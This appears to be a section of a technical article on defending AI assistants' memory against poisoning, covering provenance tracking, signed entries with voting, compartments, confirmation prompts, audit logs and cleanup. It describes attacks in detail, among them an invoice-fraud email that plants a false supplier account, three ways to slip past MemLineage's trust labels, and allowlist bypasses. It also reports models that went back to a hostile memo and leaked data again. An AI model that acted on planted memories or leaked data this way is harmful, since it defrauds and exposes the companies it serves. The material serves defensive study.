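MemLineage records the parents of each entry, meaning the texts that were in the context when the assistant wrote it. Each parent $p$ gets a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly it influenced the new entry $c$. The entry then takes the risk level of its riskiest parent, counting only parents whose weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

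$$\text{risk}(c)=\max_{p:\,w(p,c)>\tau}\text{risk}(p).$$

If every link in a chain of summaries is above the threshold, the last summary is as untrusted as the original document. The easiest option is to give every parent a weight of 1. This misses no recorded parent, but it also marks as untrusted many entries that the outside text did not influence. A second language model can estimate influence more precisely, but its estimates may shrink along the chain. In one scripted example, the first summary gets a weight of 0.9 and each later one gets 0.7 times the previous weight. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label survives four summaries and disappears at the fifth, where the weight is $0.9\times0.7^4\approx0.22$. A company that expects long chains therefore needs a lower threshold.

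When no parent passes the threshold, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou describe this default as conservative, but it is the dangerous choice for a payment. Their tests show three ways to exploit it: the assistant stores an entry without recording its parent, the attacker surrounds the hostile text with trusted text until its weight drops, or repeated summarizing gradually removes the label. Stricter settings stopped all three, but they also make the assistant refuse a sensitive action based on a reminder the user typed herself, unless the reminder has a trusted parent or she confirms it again.

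Most of the evidence for MemLineage comes from scripted attacks that involved no language model. Without a defence, three such attacks all succeeded. Signatures alone stopped one of them, and MemLineage stopped all three. These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but they provide little evidence of how often real attacks would get around it.

The researchers also ran a small test with live models, in which an assistant summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. Without defences, GPT-5.3-Codex made the forbidden call in 25% of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 20% of 10. Neither model made the call with MemLineage, but with so few trials the true rates could still be as high as 16% and 28% respectively. Six banking attacks on a deliberately gullible agent all succeeded without MemLineage and all failed with it. The checks take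 well under a millisecond per entry.

### What a signature proves

Signing memory entries protects against an attacker who breaks into the database, but not against one who tricks the assistant into saving a false memory. *SMSR* adds a code to every entry, computed from its content and a secret key on the server, and ignores entries without a valid code. Someone who breaks into the database can't produce the code. In a laboratory test on an invented company's policies, this reduced the success rate of database attacks from between 93% and 100% to zero.

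In the invoice case, the assistant reads the fraudster's email and saves the account through the official route, and the server signs the entry. The fraudster never needs direct access to the database. *SMSR* also tested false entries with valid signatures, and the signature check alone let through 93% to 100% of those attacks.

For these, *SMSR* adds a vote. The system retrieves $m$ candidate entries, draws $k$ of them at random, answers the question, and repeats this several times. A judge model sorts the answers, and the majority wins. If $t$ of the candidates are false, the chance that one draw contains none of them is

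$$p_{\text{clean}}=\binom{m-t}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

When each draw takes five of 20 candidates and one candidate is false, the chance that a draw leaves out the false entry is 0.75. The false answer can win only if at least three of five draws contain the false entry, which happens 10.4% of the time. The measured attack success rate was 8.0%. In a test where an attacker planted the false entry just by asking the agent questions, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. The share of ordinary questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%.

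The guarantee weakens fast as false entries accumulate, with the upper limit rising to 40.2% when two of the 20 candidates are false and 68.4% when three are. An assistant that acts on a false memory also tends to store copies of it. No company can know which limit applies to it, because none knows how many false entries it has.

The vote also usually rejects a true memory that appears in only one entry. If a single entry holds the packaging supplier's correct account, it too appears in only a quarter of the draws and wins a majority about 10% of the time. The judge is another problem, because it has to sort answers into correct, malicious and neither. For an invented company's policies, it could hardly do that without already knowing the right answer, which would make the vote unnecessary.

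*SMSR* also gives a proof that no filter that judges entries only by their content at retrieval can guarantee safety, because an attacker can always write a fluent false statement on the right topic. The proof depends on an unstated assumption that the filter admits such statements, since a filter that rejected every entry would be safe, though useless. Given that assumption, the conclusion is sound and matches the detectors' results on plausible facts in the last section, so a system needs some record of where an entry came from.

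### Compartments

Labels limit what an assistant may do with data it has read. A company can also limit which data the assistant can reach by splitting the repositories into compartments, each with its own assistant, credentials and memory.

In the earlier exposure model, five repositories worth 1 each, with a 2% chance of a successful attack through each, had an average loss of 0.10 with separate assistants and 0.48 with a joined one. Splitting them into a group of two and a group of three gives

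$$2\,(1-0.98^2)+3\,(1-0.98^3)\approx0.08+0.18=0.26.$$

One division thus removes nearly half of the loss, and the company still gets an assistant that can combine sources within each group.

How the repositories are divided also matters. If only the mailbox is open to attack, with a 10% chance of compromise, the loss is 0.50 when all the repositories are joined. It falls to 0.30 if the mailbox shares a compartment with two other repositories, and to 0.20 if it shares with one. The repository that strangers can write to should therefore share a compartment with few others, and none of those should hold the most valuable data.

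The purchasing manager needs mail and contracts together to answer her question about late deliveries, so a sensible split might put those two in one compartment and chat, customer records and code in the other. She can then no longer ask which customers complained after a late delivery. She could look up the deliveries in one assistant and paste the list into the other, but any hostile text in the list would go with it and look like her own words. Splitting by project or by sensitivity has the same drawback, though it affects different questions. An acquisition team would probably accept this readily, but a customer-service team may not, because its work consists of combining sources.

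Within a compartment, the assistant should check access again each time it retrieves a memory. For example, the manager who moves to another department still has a stored note about ending the contract in March. An access check when the note was saved would have passed, because she could open the file then. A check at retrieval looks up who can read the file now and withholds the note. This only works if the note still points to the file, and the company has to decide what to do with notes whose file no longer exists. Deleting them is safer, although it will sometimes remove the last record of something useful.

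### Narrower rights and better questions

Meta's "Rule of Two" turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design limit. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise it. The third property is broader than its counterpart in the trifecta, which covers only outside communication, so an agent that can alter a payment record has this property even if it can't send an email.

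The easiest property to remove is often the last, the ability to send data out. An assistant that drafts replies to suppliers doesn't need permission to send them. One that looks up contracts needs a connector that reads only one library, and GitLost showed the risk of reusing a broader token for convenience. A short list of permitted destinations blocks most routes out, provided none of the permitted services forwards requests elsewhere. EchoLeak got past such a list through a service that did.

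What remains goes to the user for confirmation. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such questions and approve them without thinking, and that an attacker can also talk them into approving. A question like "Pay the packaging supplier?" is easy to approve without thinking because the answer is obviously yes. A useful question shows the new and previous account numbers and the date of the outside email that supplied the new one. These questions should also be rare enough that people still read them.

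*PerMIT* (2026) combines a confirmation interface with a memory reader and tests them on Das and colleagues' attacks. Besides checking whether the model attempts a leak, the test tries to trigger the sending tool directly, and counts the defence as beaten if a call containing the attacker's address goes through. Companies could test their own defences this way. Otherwise, a cautious model that doesn't attempt a leak can mask a flaw in the defence until the vendor replaces the model.

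### Finding a false memory

An investigator who finds a strange entry needs to know when the assistant wrote it, in which session, from which source, and what it has influenced since. MemLineage's records show what a log for this purpose could contain. Each entry records its writer, the time, its parent entries, and fingerprints of the source data and of the context at the time of writing. Deleting an entry adds a line with its identifier and the reason but leaves the original line in place, so nobody can quietly remove a line from the log. This would have exposed Rehberger's trick of making Copilot delete its own memories.

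Where there is no such log, as in Copilot, defenders have to look for traces of the attack elsewhere. With its study of "Summarize with AI" buttons, Microsoft published three queries for finding links to AI assistants whose prefilled prompt contains words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". One searches emails, another searches Teams messages, and the third, which only works for customers who use Microsoft's link protection, lists employees who clicked such a link. The queries cover a week by default and 30 days at most.

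That window is short for this kind of attack. In Das and colleagues' tests, planted memories still worked after 100 unrelated sessions, which would take an employee with three sessions per working day about seven weeks. The queries would also miss the invoice case, which involves no such link.

Microsoft also advises users to review their saved memories, delete entries they don't remember creating, and clear the memory now and then if they have clicked doubtful links. If a recommendation looks suspicious, it advises them to ask the assistant for an explanation and references. Reviewing memories is worthwhile, although users may not notice a false account number because it looks as plausible as a real one. The assistant's explanation is less reliable because the same model writes it with the same false memory in its context.

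Microsoft classifies these cases under AML.T0080 in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The security organisation OWASP has a related entry, "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, and *SMSR* places the poisoning of stored memories under it. Shared labels help security teams recognise and report the same attack, but they don't show whether a company's own assistant would resist it.

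### Removing it

Deleting the suspicious entry is the first step, but later copies can still return afterward, as they did in the MemoryDojo experiments. The parent links in a system like MemLineage could help, because an administrator could follow them from the bad entry to everything the assistant wrote under its influence. In a product without these links, someone has to search for the account number and for every summary that mentions the supplier.

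Saved procedures need particular care because, as Dash and colleagues point out, some agents revise them after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as sound. The agent therefore treats a harmful step as more reliable each time it runs, and later steps may come to depend on it. Removing the step can then break the procedure, and restoring the first version may not help if the harmful step was already there. Deleting the whole procedure and letting the agent relearn it from a clean task is usually safer.

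An administrator who cleans an assistant's memory also has to remove the source of the hostile instructions. Leong tested a defence called Memory Sandbox, which removes the tool an agent uses to read the content of its stored facts. It stopped all leaks in eight of nine open-weight models. But in further tests, three models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI went back to the company's document library, found the hostile memo and followed it again, leaking in between 32.5% and 97.5% of runs. If the administrator leaves the fraudster's email in the mailbox, the assistant could likewise find it and follow it again, and might even save the account a second time.

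Switching off recall altogether also makes the memory useless. In Ouyang and Hou's scripted comparison, a defence of this kind blocked all three attacks and all four legitimate uses.

Expiry limits the damage from false memories that nobody finds. In the earlier formula for the total loss, $v(1+rN)$, a false memory that returned in a quarter of 40 later sessions multiplied the original loss by 11. If entries expire after 10 sessions, the factor is 3.5. An entry's age must be counted from the date of its original source. If every use renews an entry, or a copy gets a new date, the false memories that the assistant uses most will last longest. A company could exempt entries that the user has confirmed, so that she doesn't have to explain her job again every month, and let everything the assistant picked up from outside text expire quickly.

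Rollback restores the whole memory to an earlier date. It removes copies and altered entries without anyone having to identify them, but it also loses every true memory saved since then. It works only if the company knows when the hostile text arrived. If a hostile memory lay dormant for two months, last week's backup contains it too. Replacing the signing key in *SMSR* is more drastic because it invalidates every earlier memory at once.

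In the case of the false invoice address, the company should first block the affected assistant from making payments and saving new memories, and keep a copy of its memory as evidence. Then it can remove the email, the memory entry and whatever the assistant derived from them. It also has to check what the assistant has already done, because cleaning the memory won't reverse a payment, correct a changed supplier record or recall an email that gave a colleague the false account number.

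A company can rehearse cleaning an assistant's memory before a real attack. An administrator sends a test mailbox an email containing a harmless false fact, such as a made-up invoice address that belongs to the company, and waits a few weeks. Then someone else, who doesn't know the date or the wording, has to find the memory entry, identify its source and remove it. If a new session still produces the address afterwards, a copy remains somewhere. The time from planting to removal is also a realistic estimate of how long a real false memory could have influenced the assistant.
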